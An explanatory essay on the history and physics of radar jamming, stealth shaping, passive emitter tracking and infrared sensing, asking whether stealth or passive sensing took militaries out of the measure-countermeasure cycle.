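# Stealth, passive sensing and multistatic radar as ways out of the jamming contest, and whether military machine perception has a similar way out

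## How did jamming and counter-jamming work, and why did it become too costly?

Radar finds objects by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes. Armed forces have used it since the late 1930s to locate aircraft and ships at night, through cloud and far beyond visual range, and their opponents have spent almost as long trying to disrupt it. They usually do this by jamming, which means transmitting radio energy that hides or imitates the echo. Engineers call anything that defeats a sensor a countermeasure, and a change to the sensor that defeats the countermeasure a counter-countermeasure. From the Second World War to the 1970s, each side kept restoring its position by adjusting its existing equipment or fielding a variant of it, a pattern called the measure-countermeasure cycle.

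Later developments changed what the two sides were competing over. Low-observable (stealth) aircraft return and emit very little energy for a sensor to detect. Passive sensors transmit nothing, so they do not give away their position. Multistatic radars keep transmitters and receivers in different places. It is still unclear whether any of these took its owner out of the cycle of jamming and counter-jamming, or only gave it a longer advantage before the opponent responded. The same question has since come up for military machine perception, which uses models fitted to data to recognise targets. An opponent can alter an image or a signal so that the model makes errors, and some people think the defender cannot win that contest. The radar contest is older, and there are equations and loss records for studying it.

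### How a radar finds an aircraft

A simple radar sends a short pulse through a directional antenna and waits for an echo. Radio waves travel 300,000 kilometres in a second, so an echo that arrives after a thousandth of a second has come from something 150 kilometres away. The direction of the antenna gives the bearing.

The difficulty is that the echo is very weak. The pulse spreads out on its way to the aircraft, so the power that reaches each square metre falls with the square of the distance. The aircraft scatters a little of that power, and the scattered part spreads out again on the way back. Two squares multiplied together make a fourth power. Students of *Objective 3.10*, a lesson from an electrical engineering course, learn the radar range equation in this form, give or take the choice of letters:

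S = P G² σ λ² / ( (4π)³ R⁴ )

- S is the power of the echo at the receiver, in watts.
- P is the power that the radar transmits, in watts.
- G is the gain of the radar's antenna: how many times more strongly it sends power in its pointing direction than an antenna that radiates equally in every direction. It appears squared because the same antenna sends and receives.
- σ is the target's radar cross section, in square metres.
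- λ is the wavelength, in metres.
- R is the distance from radar to target, in metres.

The term σ is the target's radar cross section, which IEEE's *Radar cross section* defines as the area of an imaginary perfect reflector, scattering equally in all directions, that would return as much power to the radar as the target does. It is not the aircraft's physical size. It changes with the aircraft's shape and surface material, the fuel tanks and weapons under its wings, the radar's frequency and the angle of view, so the single figure people quote for an aircraft is a simplification. A typical fighter seen from the nose has a cross section of about one square metre, according to *Antenna RCS Reduction*, a chapter in a textbook on airborne radar. A low-observable aircraft seen from the same angle may have one of 0.01 square metres.

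Every receiver has some weakest echo that it can pick out of its own background noise. Call that power m, put it in place of S, and solve for the distance. The result is the detection range, D:

D = ( P G² σ λ² / ( (4π)³ m ) )^(1/4)

Detection range varies with the fourth root of radar cross section, so making an aircraft slightly less reflective does little to hide it. Halving its cross section reduces the range at which a radar can detect it by only 16 percent. Range also varies with the fourth root of transmitted power, so a radar needs sixteen times the power to double its range.

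### Noise, deception and chaff

The aircraft can instead carry a transmitter, tune it to the radar's frequency and fill the receiver with noise. The jammer starts with a large advantage, because its signal makes the trip only once. The jamming power that arrives at the radar is

N = J g G λ² / ( (4π)² R² )

where J is the jammer's power and g the gain of its antenna. Jamming falls with the square of the distance and the echo with the fourth power. Divide the one into the other and most of the terms cancel:

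S / N = P G σ / ( 4π J g R² )

This is the self-protection jamming equation, "self-protection" meaning that the jammer rides on the aircraft it hides. As the aircraft closes in, R shrinks and the ratio climbs, until it reaches the smallest value at which the radar can make out the echo. Call that value k. The distance at which this happens is the burn-through range, B:

B = √( P G σ / ( 4π J g k ) )

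The worked example in *Objective 3.10* has a radar that transmits 3,000 watts with an antenna gain of 2,000 and needs an echo-to-jamming ratio of at least 0.04. The aircraft has a radar cross section of 20 square metres and carries a 100-watt jammer with a gain of 5. Burn-through occurs at 691 metres, when the aircraft is almost overhead. At 50 kilometres, the jamming reaching the radar is about 130,000 times stronger than the echo, even though the jammer transmits a thirtieth of the radar's power. These are classroom numbers that favour the jammer, since they assume all its power is on exactly the right frequency. A radar that hops between frequencies forces the jammer to spread its power across the whole band, so only a small fraction of that power interferes with the radar at any moment.

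Burn-through range varies with the square root of radar cross section, so it responds to a change in σ much faster than detection range does. The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (1997) sets both relations beside a third, for the jammer power that an aircraft needs to keep its burn-through range where it was:

| Radar cross section falls to | Detection range falls to | Burn-through range falls to | Jammer power needed for the old burn-through range |
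| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/10 | 56% | 32% | 1/10 |
| 1/100 | 32% | 10% | 1/100 |
| 1/1000 | 18% | 3% | 1/1000 |

For most of the contest, nobody did much to reduce σ. Radar designers raised P and G or moved to frequencies that the jammers did not cover, and jammer designers raised J and g and followed them to the new frequencies. Progress was slow because a radar has to quadruple its power to double its burn-through range, and the jammer then has to quadruple its own power to cancel the advantage. Clark and Gunzinger (2017) write in *Winning the Airwaves*, a study from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, that American engineers had looked into reducing radar signatures since the 1950s. The first acknowledged American aircraft to use stealth shaping did not fly until the 1970s.

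A radar crew that sees noise knows that someone is jamming, but deceptive jamming conceals this. A radar tracking a target processes only signals that arrive within a short window around the predicted time of the next echo, called the range gate. The jammer receives the radar's pulse and sends back a copy slightly stronger than the true echo, so the gate settles on the copy. The jammer then delays each copy slightly more than the last, which draws the gate outward, away from the aircraft. When the jammer switches off, the gate contains no echo and the radar must start its search again.

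In 1940, German bombers were finding their targets by following radio beams, and the British had to choose between jamming the beams and distorting them. According to USAF Test Pilot School's *Electronic Combat Systems* (1989), they distorted the beams because the Germans would most likely have abandoned a beam they knew to be useless.

Chaff is a cloud of metal strips that returns a bigger echo than the aircraft that dropped it, without needing a transmitter. Each strip is about half as long as the radar's wavelength and acts as a small antenna, taking in the radar's energy and sending it out again. A 2.5 gigahertz radar has a wavelength of 12 centimetres, so the strips should be about 6 centimetres long.

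British and German commanders both held chaff back for fear that the other side would copy it. The Royal Air Force finally used it over Hamburg on the night of 24–25 July 1943. According to the USAF Test Pilot School text, 791 bombers each dropped a bundle of 2,000 strips every minute, German radars showed the equivalent of 12,000 aircraft, and British losses fell from 5.4 percent to 1.5 percent. *Succeeding in 21st Century Battle Network Competitions*, a later briefing by Stillion and Clark, gives figures of 746 bombers and about 11,000 false echoes. It also explains that the effect was so complete because the German radars for gun-laying, for ground control of fighters and for the fighters themselves all worked near the same frequency, so one kind of strip worked against all of them. The Germans recovered quickly, largely without new electronics. Ground controllers stopped trying to steer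 each fighter to a single bomber and broadcast a running commentary on the whole stream, while day fighters gathered over the burning city and found their targets by eye.

### Jammer, missile, decoy

Through the 1960s and 1970s, the Soviet Union built more and better anti-ship cruise missiles, many of which used a small radar in the nose to find their target. According to Clark and Gunzinger, the US Navy concluded that guns and interceptor missiles could not stop a large salvo, and in the mid-1970s it chose the SLQ-32, a shipboard system that detects the missile's radar and, in its most capable version, also jams or deceives it.

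The Soviets made their missiles fly lower, or launched them from submarines, so that the ship would detect them later. The Navy responded by putting receivers on helicopters, which could detect missiles beyond the ship's horizon. The Soviets also built missiles that could home in on the jamming, or hold their last good bearing if jamming disrupted their guidance.

Home-on-jam guidance reverses the burn-through calculation. Jamming hides a ship from a missile that follows the radar echo until the missile gets close, but a missile that follows the jamming can track the ship more easily as the jamming power increases. The ship therefore needs a signal that draws the missile elsewhere. The United States and Australia developed Nulka, a decoy that the ship launches to lure the missile away.

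None of the steps in this sequence was conceptually new. The missile gained another guidance mode, and the ship's transmitter moved off the ship. Each step worked, but the side that took it then had to expect a countermeasure. By the late 1970s the Navy was planning to shoot down Soviet bombers before they could launch their missiles, but longer-range missiles then made that harder too.

### The price over Vietnam and in 1973

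The largest test of jamming after 1945 began over North Vietnam in July 1965, when a Soviet-made guided missile, the SA-2, brought down its first American aircraft there. Stillion and Clark (2015) reconstructed the campaign from declassified records in *What It Takes to Win*, the longer CSBA study from which Clark and Gunzinger take their history. Gunners in the Second World War and Korea fired about 16,000 heavy shells for each aircraft they hit, while SA-2 crews at first fired ten missiles. The missile could follow a weaving aircraft, and flying higher did not protect the aircraft.

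The Americans sent aircraft to hunt the missile's guidance radar, and from late 1966 they hung jamming pods on their fighter-bombers. A single pod put out about 400 watts against the radar's 600 kilowatts and had little effect, but pods on four or more aircraft in a carefully spaced formation had a dramatic effect. The North Vietnamese sent fighters to break up the formations. In July 1967 their missile crews began to track by hand and to home on the jamming, and American losses to missiles rose from two in June to eleven in November. The Americans then used a new pod to jam the radio beacon by which the ground radar followed its own missile. Most missiles crashed within seconds of the start of guidance, and losses dropped to two in December. In 1968 Soviet engineers obtained pods from lost aircraft. By 1972 the beacon used other frequencies, and the Americans could no longer jam it this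 way.

The jamming worked against the missiles. Over the whole campaign, it took about 48 of them to bring down one aircraft. But crews who flew low to escape the missiles came within range of the guns, which accounted for 457 of the 805 American losses, compared with 109 for the missiles. Stillion and Clark estimate that the defences also diverted 44,700 fighter-bomber sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) from bombing to escort and suppression. They call this virtual attrition, and reckon that, together with the loss of accuracy, it reduced the campaign's effect by a quarter or more.

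Clark and Gunzinger compress the bill into two figures. Towards the end of the war, they write, half to three quarters of the aircraft in an American strike package (the group of aircraft that flies a raid together) had the job of suppressing air defences. And losses reached 2 percent per strike package in 1972 and in the Arab-Israeli war, which uses up about a quarter of the strike force in 15 missions. The sum behind the quarter is compound interest in reverse. If 98 percent of the aircraft come back each time, the share left after 15 missions with no replacements is

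0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74

so about 26 percent have gone.

They misname both campaigns. They put the 1972 losses in "Operation Rolling Thunder II", but Rolling Thunder had ended on 1 November 1968, and the losses came in Linebacker II, the bombing of the Hanoi region from 18 to 29 December 1972. Their "1972–1973 Arab-Israeli War" is the Yom Kippur War of October 1973. The 2 percent figure is about right as a loss rate per sortie. Stillion and Clark count fifteen B-52 bombers lost in almost 750 missions over Hanoi, and *The Simulation-Reality Mismatch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives fifteen in 729, or 2.06 percent. Israel lost about fifty aircraft in some 2,600 combat sorties in the first four days of the Yom Kippur War, or 1.9 percent. The average for American strike aircraft in Rolling Thunder had been 0.27 percent.

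The share of aircraft on suppression duty is less certain. Stillion and Clark's figures show that 63 percent of sorties in Rolling Thunder as a whole were strike sorties, which leaves 37 percent for everything else, including reconnaissance. Their briefing adds that by 1968 support aircraft often outnumbered strike aircraft. For Linebacker II they count 770 support sorties, including fighter escorts, and almost 750 bomber sorties, which puts the support share at 51 percent. There is therefore good evidence for a share of half, and much less for three quarters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US stealth advantage will erode study says* compares 770 supporting "aircraft" with 206 B-52s, which inflates the support share to nearly four fifths because the first number counts flights and the second counts airframes.

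The combat record gives reason to doubt Clark and Gunzinger's claim that all this made the cycle unsustainable. In 1973 Israel lost between 102 and 106 of its roughly 406 combat aircraft in twenty days, about the predicted quarter, but the loss rate did not stay at 2 percent. It fell to about 0.3 percent after the first week, once Egypt and Syria had fired most of their missiles and Israeli attacks on the batteries had begun to take effect. The defenders of Hanoi had almost run out of missiles too. Then in June 1982 Israel attacked Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley, which had modern Soviet equipment. Analysts' models of similar defences had predicted losses of 10 to 20 percent, but Israel lost no aircraft in 1,100 sorties by non-stealthy fighters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

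So an air force without stealth could still win this contest, sometimes overwhelmingly. But against a well-stocked defence, it seems it could expect to lose aircraft on around 2 percent of sorties in the opening days, and to fly about as many sorties to protect its bombers as to bomb. American planners thinking about a long war with the Soviet Union, whose defences were better than North Vietnam's, had reason to look for an alternative.

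### Phases, and a test for leaving one

Clark and Gunzinger divide this history into three phases. In the first, from the First World War into the 1930s, forces transmitted with radios and early radars while their opponents mostly listened, using direction finders to locate the transmitters. Jamming was possible but seldom worthwhile, because armies moved at walking pace and listeners had time to act on what they overheard. In the second, from the Second World War through most of the Cold War, both sides transmitted. Radar and jammers had become small enough for aircraft to carry, and a bomber flying at several hundred knots had moved on before an opponent could act on its last known position. The third phase sets stealth against networks of passive and low-power sensors.

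They argue that improvements within a phase give temporary advantages, while the side that first moves to the next phase gets a more lasting one. They also urge the Pentagon and Congress to pay for another shift, towards sensors and countermeasures that emit little or nothing, and a history in which phase changes bring the lasting rewards helps their case. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored the 2015 study on which theirs builds, and in that study Stillion and Clark credit DARPA with a critical role in creating stealth. None of this makes the history false, but it is a reason to check how much the argument depends on how they divide that history into phases.

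If one decides in hindsight which advances opened a new phase, and picks the ones that lasted, then phase changes last by definition. Temporary gains can also be worth having. Between late 1943 and mid-1944, a British bomber crew's chance of surviving a thirty-mission tour rose from about 20 percent to about 80 percent. Stillion and Clark attribute this largely to navigation aids, jamming and specialised electronic warfare units, all of which belonged to the second phase. The war ended before the Germans could reverse this gain.

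A usable test therefore needs something besides duration. Stillion and Clark supply it when they describe a new regime as one that reduces or removes the physical effect on which the opponent's sensors depend. An opponent in that position has nothing left to tune. Call such a change an exit. It has to meet three conditions:

1. The rival cannot restore its position by adjusting the equipment it has, for instance with more power, a new frequency or a revised tactic.
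2. The rival has to field a different kind of system.
3. The advantage outlasts an ordinary round of the cycle.

By Stillion and Clark's count, the average round, from a new electronic system to its first countermeasure, shortened from almost three months early in the Second World War to about 45 days by the start of 1944. Even the slower rounds ended within a year. GEE, a British radio navigation aid, took 21 months to develop and was useless over Germany 267 days after its debut. In peacetime, procurement sets the pace, so years without a war are by themselves weak evidence about the third condition.

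Two older cases illustrate the test. In January 1943 British bombers began to use H2S, a ground-mapping radar on a much shorter wavelength than the Germans expected. German engineers had a captured set within days, but they needed until September to give their night fighters a receiver that could home on it. The response was slow, but it was a radar detector for another waveband, so H2S fails the second condition. The SA-2 missile comes closer to passing. Weaving and climbing, which had protected aircraft from guns, did not restore the attacker's position, and about eighteen months passed before jamming pods were widespread on American fighter-bombers. The SA-2 arguably took air defence out of the old contest between gun and bomber, but it led to a new contest between missile and jammer, which had its own cycle.

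## How does a stealth aircraft change what radar and jamming can do?

A low-observable aircraft reduces its radar cross section by a factor of a hundred, a thousand or more, mostly through its shape. Both sides in the jamming contest had mostly not tried to change radar cross section.

### How shape turns the echo away

A flat metal plate shows how much direction matters. In his lectures on radar cross section, Fuhs takes a square plate ten centimetres on a side, facing a radar that works at 8.5 gigahertz (a wavelength of 3.5 centimetres). The plate's radar cross section is about one square metre. A metal sphere has to be more than a metre across to return as much, because it scatters the radar's energy in every direction, while the plate sends nearly all of it straight back. For a plate of area A that faces the radar,

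σ = 4π A² / λ²

so a plate one metre on a side has a radar cross section of about 10,000 square metres at the same frequency.

The plate loses this echo when it tilts by just one degree, because the waves from its near half arrive back half a wavelength out of step with those from its far half and cancel them. At larger angles the plate gives a weak echo that rises and falls as the angle changes. When the plate is tilted 30 degrees about one of its edges, the peaks reach about one square metre, a ten-thousandth of the head-on value. That is still about as much as a typical fighter returns when seen from the nose, and it comes from the two edges that lie square to the radar. If the plate is rotated so that a corner is nearest the radar, the same calculation gives peaks below a thousandth of a square metre.

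Designers of stealth aircraft slope every large surface away from the directions where radars are likely to be, and sweep the edges so that they aren't perpendicular to those directions either. Where possible, they make the edges of the wings, tail and doors parallel, which concentrates the reflections in a few narrow directions. They also avoid surfaces that meet at right angles, because these reflect radar waves back toward their source over a wide range of angles.

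### Edges, and what Ufimtsev made calculable

In the 1950s nobody could calculate the radar cross section of a whole aircraft. Aronstein (1996), in *The Development and Application of Aircraft Radar Cross Section Prediction Methodology*, explains that Maxwell's equations, which govern radio waves, have exact solutions only for a few simple shapes, such as a sphere or an infinitely long wedge. Lockheed tested models of its A-12 spy plane on a measurement range and changed them by trial and error. This reduced the radar cross section of the A-12, which first flew in 1962, but not enough to avoid detection.

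The usual approximation, physical optics, treats each point on the metal surface as if it belonged to an infinite flat sheet. The radar wave drives a current in the sheet, the current radiates, and the sum of the radiation from all the points is the echo. The figures for the tilted plate come from this method. The assumption fails near an edge, because the current can't flow past the edge and has to run along it. On an ordinary aircraft this error hardly matters, because the mirror-like reflections are much stronger than the echo from the edges. Once shaping has removed those reflections, the edges may produce most of the remaining echo, and physical optics calculates their contribution incorrectly.

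The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev (1962), in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, worked out a correction. He splits the surface current J into a "uniform" part J₀, which physical optics already covers, and a "nonuniform" part J₁, which comes from edges, bends and curves:

J = J₀ + J₁

J₁ is comparable to J₀ only within about a wavelength of an edge. On a body much larger than that, each short stretch of edge therefore behaves like the edge of an infinitely long wedge, and Arnold Sommerfeld had solved the wedge problem exactly in the 1890s. Ufimtsev subtracts the physical-optics answer for the wedge from Sommerfeld's exact answer. The difference is the edge's own contribution, which he adds to the physical-optics echo of the real body, edge by edge. He also calculates the scattering when a wave runs across the surface and strikes a second edge. L. A. Vaynshteyn,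 who wrote the book's foreword, points out that the edge currents sometimes supply the main part of the scattered field.

In the same decade the American mathematician Joseph Keller also built a theory of diffraction on Sommerfeld's solution for a wedge. His method traces rays from each edge, but it fails where many rays reach the radar in phase, as they do from the circular lip of an engine intake seen head-on. Aronstein notes that Ufimtsev's method still gives an answer there.

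Ufimtsev gets much of the credit for stealth. Ben Rich, who oversaw the F-117 project at Lockheed, compared his work to the Rosetta Stone, and IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction* gives it a central role in the design methods of the Skunk Works, Lockheed's advanced projects unit. The US Air Force translated his book in 1971 and made it available to American aircraft companies. But Aronstein says some research centres already knew the work, and Northrop's engineers cited it in their own reports. The book's examples are strips, discs, cylinders and cones, so aircraft designers still had a lot to do before they could use it.

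### What coatings add

The earliest attempts to hide aircraft from radar used absorbent materials and had little or no success. One American coating, MX-410, was so heavy that an aircraft covered in it could often barely take off.

An absorber turns some of the radar wave's energy into heat. The simplest kind is also a quarter of a wavelength thick, so the wave reflected from the metal underneath travels half a wavelength further than the wave reflected from the front, and the two cancel. The layer can be less than a centimetre thick for a radar with a wavelength of three centimetres, but might have to be half a metre thick for a wavelength of two metres.

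To reduce radar cross section a thousandfold, a coating alone would also have to absorb 99.9 percent of the radar energy at every angle and frequency that mattered. Coatings are more useful on an aircraft whose shape has already removed the strong reflections, because they only have to absorb what is left.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Stealth was a gamble 50 years ago. It's still a good bet* describes how the F-117 combined the two. Layers of absorbent material covered its angled surfaces, a metal film on the cockpit windows kept radar waves off the pilot's helmet, and a grid covered each engine intake. Technicians spent hours filling seams and fastener heads with caulk and tape, because even small bumps returned an echo.

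### From a 1974 study to the F-117 and B-2

DARPA's own history, *Stealth*, traces the programme to a 1974 study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. The study identified the spread of networked air defences as a significant threat to American aircraft. War games of a Soviet invasion through the Fulda Gap in Germany suggested that NATO would find it extremely hard to win unless its aircraft became better at surviving.

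DARPA asked five companies how small an aircraft's radar signature would have to be to go practically undetected at a useful range, and whether they could build such an aircraft. McDonnell Douglas was the first to find what looked like the right threshold, but could not design an aircraft that met it. DARPA had not invited Lockheed because it did not know about the company's secret work on the A-12, but later let Lockheed join under a one-dollar contract.

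Lockheed based its design on Echo 1, a computer program that predicted the radar echo from a given shape. According to DARPA, the program could calculate in only two dimensions, so the designers built the aircraft out of flat facets. After Lockheed and Northrop tested models on a radar range, DARPA picked Lockheed to build two demonstrators under the name Have Blue. The first flew in 1977. Both eventually crashed, but they had already proved the concept. The F-117 followed in 1981 and entered service in 1983. Northrop went on to build Tacit Blue, a surveillance aircraft that was the first to reduce its radar signature with curved surfaces, and the B-2 bomber built on that work.

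The sponsors wanted to lower the defender's chances of detecting an aircraft, tracking it and aiming a weapon at it. In 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, revealed the technology and told reporters that it made existing air defences "essentially ineffective". He was defending the Carter administration's record in an election year, but his claim can be checked. If it is true, the Soviet Union could not have made its air defences effective again with the equipment it had, which is the first condition for an exit from the jamming contest.

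### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Take a conventional aircraft with a radar cross section of 5 square metres and a low-observable one with 0.005 square metres, a thousandth as much. Both fly at 900 kilometres an hour, high enough for the horizon not to matter, and the conventional aircraft carries a 1,000-watt jammer. Detection range falls with the fourth root of the reduction and burn-through range with the square root:

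200 km × (1/1000)^(1/4) ≈ 36 km

20 km × (1/1000)^(1/2) ≈ 0.6 km

| | Conventional aircraft | Low-observable aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radar cross section | 5 m² | 0.005 m² |
| Detection range without jamming | 200 km | 36 km |
| Time from detection until the aircraft is overhead | 13 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Burn-through range with the 1,000-watt jammer | 20 km | 0.6 km |
| Jammer power for a burn-through range of 20 km | 1,000 W | 1 W |

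If five such radars stand 200 kilometres apart along a 1,000-kilometre border, a conventional aircraft crossing midway between two of them comes within range of both while it is still 173 kilometres from the border. The low-observable aircraft can take the same route and stay 64 kilometres outside the range of either. For that aircraft, the gap between neighbouring radars is 129 kilometres wide, and almost two thirds of the border is open.

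The defender can still respond by buying more of the same radars. Fifteen would close the line, although an aircraft that crossed where two coverage circles meet would appear only for an instant. Covering a whole country is much harder, because the area each radar covers has shrunk to about a thirty-second of what it was. Brown's "essentially ineffective" is therefore a slight overstatement, because a rich defender could protect a few places with old equipment, though it could hardly protect a continent.

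Increasing transmitter power is a worse answer. By the same fourth-root rule, getting the 200 kilometres back takes a thousand times as much power. The SA-2's guidance radar, which put out 600 kilowatts, would need 600 megawatts. Cadirci (2009), in *RF Stealth (or Low Observable) and Counter-RF Stealth Technologies*, a master's thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, points out that most of the extra energy goes into empty space, and that larger generators and antennas are cumbersome on a mobile radar.

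The radar could instead use a bigger antenna. Gain appears squared in the radar equation, so 32 times the gain would be enough, but at the same wavelength this takes 32 times the antenna area. It also narrows the beam, so a search radar has 32 times as many directions to check and proportionally less time for each.

Raising the radar's power also makes it easier to find. The signal travels only one way to reach a receiver on the aircraft, so a thousandfold increase in power lets the aircraft detect the radar from about 32 times as far away, up to the horizon. The defender could instead try to make its own receiver a thousand times more sensitive, but then it has to tell aircraft from birds. People have compared the F-117's radar cross section to a hummingbird's.

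### The aircraft's own silence

A small radar cross section does little to hide an aircraft that keeps transmitting, because a receiver on the ground can pick up its radar or radio directly. Crews therefore switch off or restrict anything that radiates, a practice called emission control. One American limit works out at about 0.4 millionths of a watt at a system's antenna. Even a receiver can exceed this limit, because many receivers contain a small oscillator whose signal can leak out through the antenna.

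The F-117 carried no radar and found its targets with infrared sensors, which pick up heat and emit nothing. Its radio antennas had to retract for full stealth, so in 1991 its pilots flew their first missions over Iraq in radio silence. But the F-117 guided its bombs with a laser, and pilots sometimes brought them home because cloud or smoke hid the target.

Aircraft can also find enemy radars by listening for their signals. Clark and Gunzinger describe tactics the US Navy was developing for its Growler jamming aircraft to locate hostile transmitters this way, alone or with other aircraft.

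Some missions still need a radar, so DARPA's stealth programme also worked on radars whose signals are hard to intercept, known as low-probability-of-intercept radars. A radar's detection range depends on the total energy in its signal, while a simple intercept receiver responds to the power at any one moment. A 10-kilowatt pulse that lasts a microsecond has the same energy as a 10-watt pulse that lasts a millisecond. If the long pulse follows a code, the radar can match the echo against the code and measure distance as precisely as with the short pulse. A receiver that does not know the code has to detect a signal with a thousandth of the power, so its detection range falls by a factor of about 32. The radar can also change frequency constantly, keep its beam narrow and transmit no more power than it needs.

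This protection is less durable than shaping because an opponent can counter it with a better receiver or better signal processing, which are ordinary moves in the measure-countermeasure cycle.

### Limits built into the design

No aircraft has a radar cross section of 0.005 square metres from every angle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Radar Game* calls a signature that is the same from all sides a "fuzzball", and treats a perfectly stealthy fuzzball as hypothetical. Lockheed optimised the F-117's stealth for the nose and tail, which face a radar as the aircraft approaches and leaves. Mark Lewis, a former Pentagon director of defence research and engineering, told the magazine that crews had to fly early stealth aircraft at a particular orientation to a radar, and that newer designs are stealthy from more angles.

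In the border example, an aircraft midway between the two radars is at its closest to both and shows each of them its side. If its radar cross section from the side is 0.5 square metres, a hundred times the value from the nose, the detection range is 112 kilometres, and both radars, each 100 kilometres away, can detect it as it passes between them. The gap in coverage exists only for an aircraft that keeps the angles that reflect least towards the radars. F-117 planners used a computer program that pilots called Elvira, which held data on the world's known air-defence radars and suggested how to fly against each. Gregory Feest, who flew the F-117 in the opening attack of 1991, said that some radars could detect the aircraft, especially at close range, and that the aim was to keep that time short.

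Lockheed also designed the F-117 against the frequencies of fire-control radars, which track a target precisely enough to guide a missile. The theory of shaping assumes that the parts of an aircraft are much larger than the radar's wavelength. This is true of almost every part at the few centimetres that fire-control radars use, but the assumption is less accurate for early-warning radars, whose wavelengths can reach one to three metres. An early-warning radar may therefore detect a stealth aircraft that the missile battery cannot track, a risk the designers accepted. Shaping also sends most of the radar energy in other directions, where a separate receiver might detect it. The F-117 was not invulnerable, and a Serbian missile shot one down in 1999.

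### Why stealth aircraft still jam

Stealth aircraft still fly with jammers and decoys, and other aircraft still jam on their behalf, which suggests that stealth has not taken its owners out of the jamming contest.

Cadirci replies that the two work better together, because an aircraft with a smaller radar cross section needs less jamming and can use smaller, cheaper decoys. Support jammers can also stay further from the radar. The power a support jammer needs is proportional to the target's radar cross section and to the square of the jammer's distance from the radar. In the worked example, a jammer that had to fly 40 kilometres from the radar to cover the conventional aircraft could cover the low-observable one from 200 kilometres with a fortieth of the power. Needing so much less jamming support would matter a great deal to an air force that once flew about as many sorties to protect its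 bombers as to bomb.

The objection is still partly right, because the cycle of jamming and filtering continues. If a defender learns to filter out nine tenths of the jamming, the jammer needs ten times the power, whether or not the aircraft is stealthy. But that increase is much easier to meet when jamming for a stealthy aircraft, where power has to rise from 1 watt to 10, than for a non-stealthy one, where it has to rise from 1,000 watts to 10,000.

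In the example, a one-watt jammer cuts the radar's detection range for the aircraft from 36 kilometres to about 20. But jamming also gives the defender a signal to listen for, so the crew has a reason to use it sparingly.

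## What changes when the defender only listens and looks?

An aircraft that returns almost no radar echo still burns fuel, makes noise and usually has to use a radio. Passive sensors detect what the aircraft itself gives off, and they transmit nothing. (Passive radar transmits nothing either, but it picks up echoes of other people's broadcasts, so it belongs with the radars that separate transmitter and receiver.)

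An aircraft's own emissions travel only one way to the receiver, so reducing its radio emissions to a hundredth of their original power reduces the range at which they can be detected to a tenth. The same proportional cut in radar cross section reduces a radar's detection range by less. But the aircraft also emits signals from its engines, which no pilot can switch off for long.

### Locating a transmitter

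The oldest method is to cross two bearings. Two receivers some distance apart each measure the direction of a signal, and the transmitter lies where the two lines meet. Janes (2021) describes a Czech system, PLESS, that works mainly this way, with a range of up to 700 kilometres and an error in direction of less than half a degree. At 700 kilometres, an error of half a degree shifts the line about six kilometres to either side, which is accurate enough for early warning but not for aiming a missile.

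Timing is more precise. Emmett's *Silent Trackers*, a history published by the Royal Air Force, credits the idea of tracking aircraft by timing to Vlastimil Pech, a Czech engineer who wanted to use the pulses from the aircraft's own radar. A pulse reaches the nearest of several ground stations first. The difference in arrival time between two stations, multiplied by the speed of light, gives how much further the aircraft is from one than from the other. On a map, all the points that fit this difference lie on a curve called a hyperbola. A third station gives a second hyperbola, and the aircraft is where the two cross. Finding its height as well normally takes a fourth station.

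Light travels 3 metres in 10 nanoseconds, so a 10-nanosecond timing error is an error of 3 metres in the path. Stejskal (2019), in *PET sensor VERA-NG as a part of GBAD*, a presentation by the maker of the current Czech system, works out what this means for two stations 15 kilometres apart:

3 m / 15,000 m = 0.0002 radians

0.0002 × 100 km = 20 m

The sideways error for an aircraft 100 kilometres away is therefore 20 metres. The error in distance is larger. Suppose three stations stand in a line, 15 kilometres apart, and the aircraft is 100 kilometres straight out from the middle one. The pulse travels about 1,120 metres further to each outer station than to the middle one. If the measurements of this extra distance for both outer stations are wrong by 3 metres in the same direction, the calculated distance to the aircraft changes by about 270 metres.

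Pech's first system, Kopáč, was ready for service in 1963, but operators had to do some of the tracking by hand. Its automatic successor, Ramona, reached the Soviet Union in 1981. Tamara followed in 1986 and could also track an aircraft's navigation and communication signals. VERA and VERA-NG came later, and ERA's *TDOA Based PET Antennas* lists the antenna unit at 100 kilograms, down from 1,200 for Tamara. Ukraine built its own system, Kolchuga. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2002) warned that if Iraq had acquired Kolchuga stations and operated them together, it might be able to track allied aircraft without radar.

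Emmett argues that Ramona could have led NATO to disaster in the 1980s. NATO planned to open an air war by jamming Soviet radars, but each jamming aircraft would have given the Ramona stations a stronger signal to track. The Soviets could have jammed NATO's radars and still followed the battle. The stations could also distinguish friend from enemy, because different types of radar send recognisably different pulses.

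None of this was tested in war, and much of Emmett's material came from Zdenek Beran, one of the leading developers of Ramona and Tamara. At least one of Emmett's examples seems overstated. He writes that passive tracking would have cancelled the advantage of the Tornado, a British strike aircraft that flew low to stay under Soviet radar and used its own radar to follow the terrain. But the horizon limits listening stations too. From an antenna 20 metres up, the line of sight (allowing for the slight bending of radio waves in the atmosphere) reaches about 430 kilometres to an aircraft at 10,000 metres, but only about 50 kilometres to one at 60 metres, a distance a Tornado at that height covers in a little over three minutes.

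Emmett also says that NATO never developed countermeasures because it barely recognised the threat. The fact that Ramona went uncountered for so long is therefore weak evidence that NATO could not have countered it.

### Seeing heat

Every warm surface gives off infrared radiation, and the amount rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. An infrared search and track sensor scans the sky for small warm points and follows them. On an aircraft it can pick up hot engine parts, exhaust gas, reflected sunlight and skin warmed by the passing air. In air at −53°C, which is normal at high altitude, the leading edges of an aircraft warm to roughly −21°C at 0.85 times the speed of sound. At 1.6 times the speed of sound they reach about 60°C and radiate three times as much as at the lower speed. A fast aircraft may be detectable from the front even if its engines are well hidden.

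Stealth has made these sensors more attractive to fighter designers. According to *AESA radar and IRST against low observable threats*, modern fighter radars can detect and track targets at 50 nautical miles (93 kilometres) or more, but stealth cuts that range to about a third or less.

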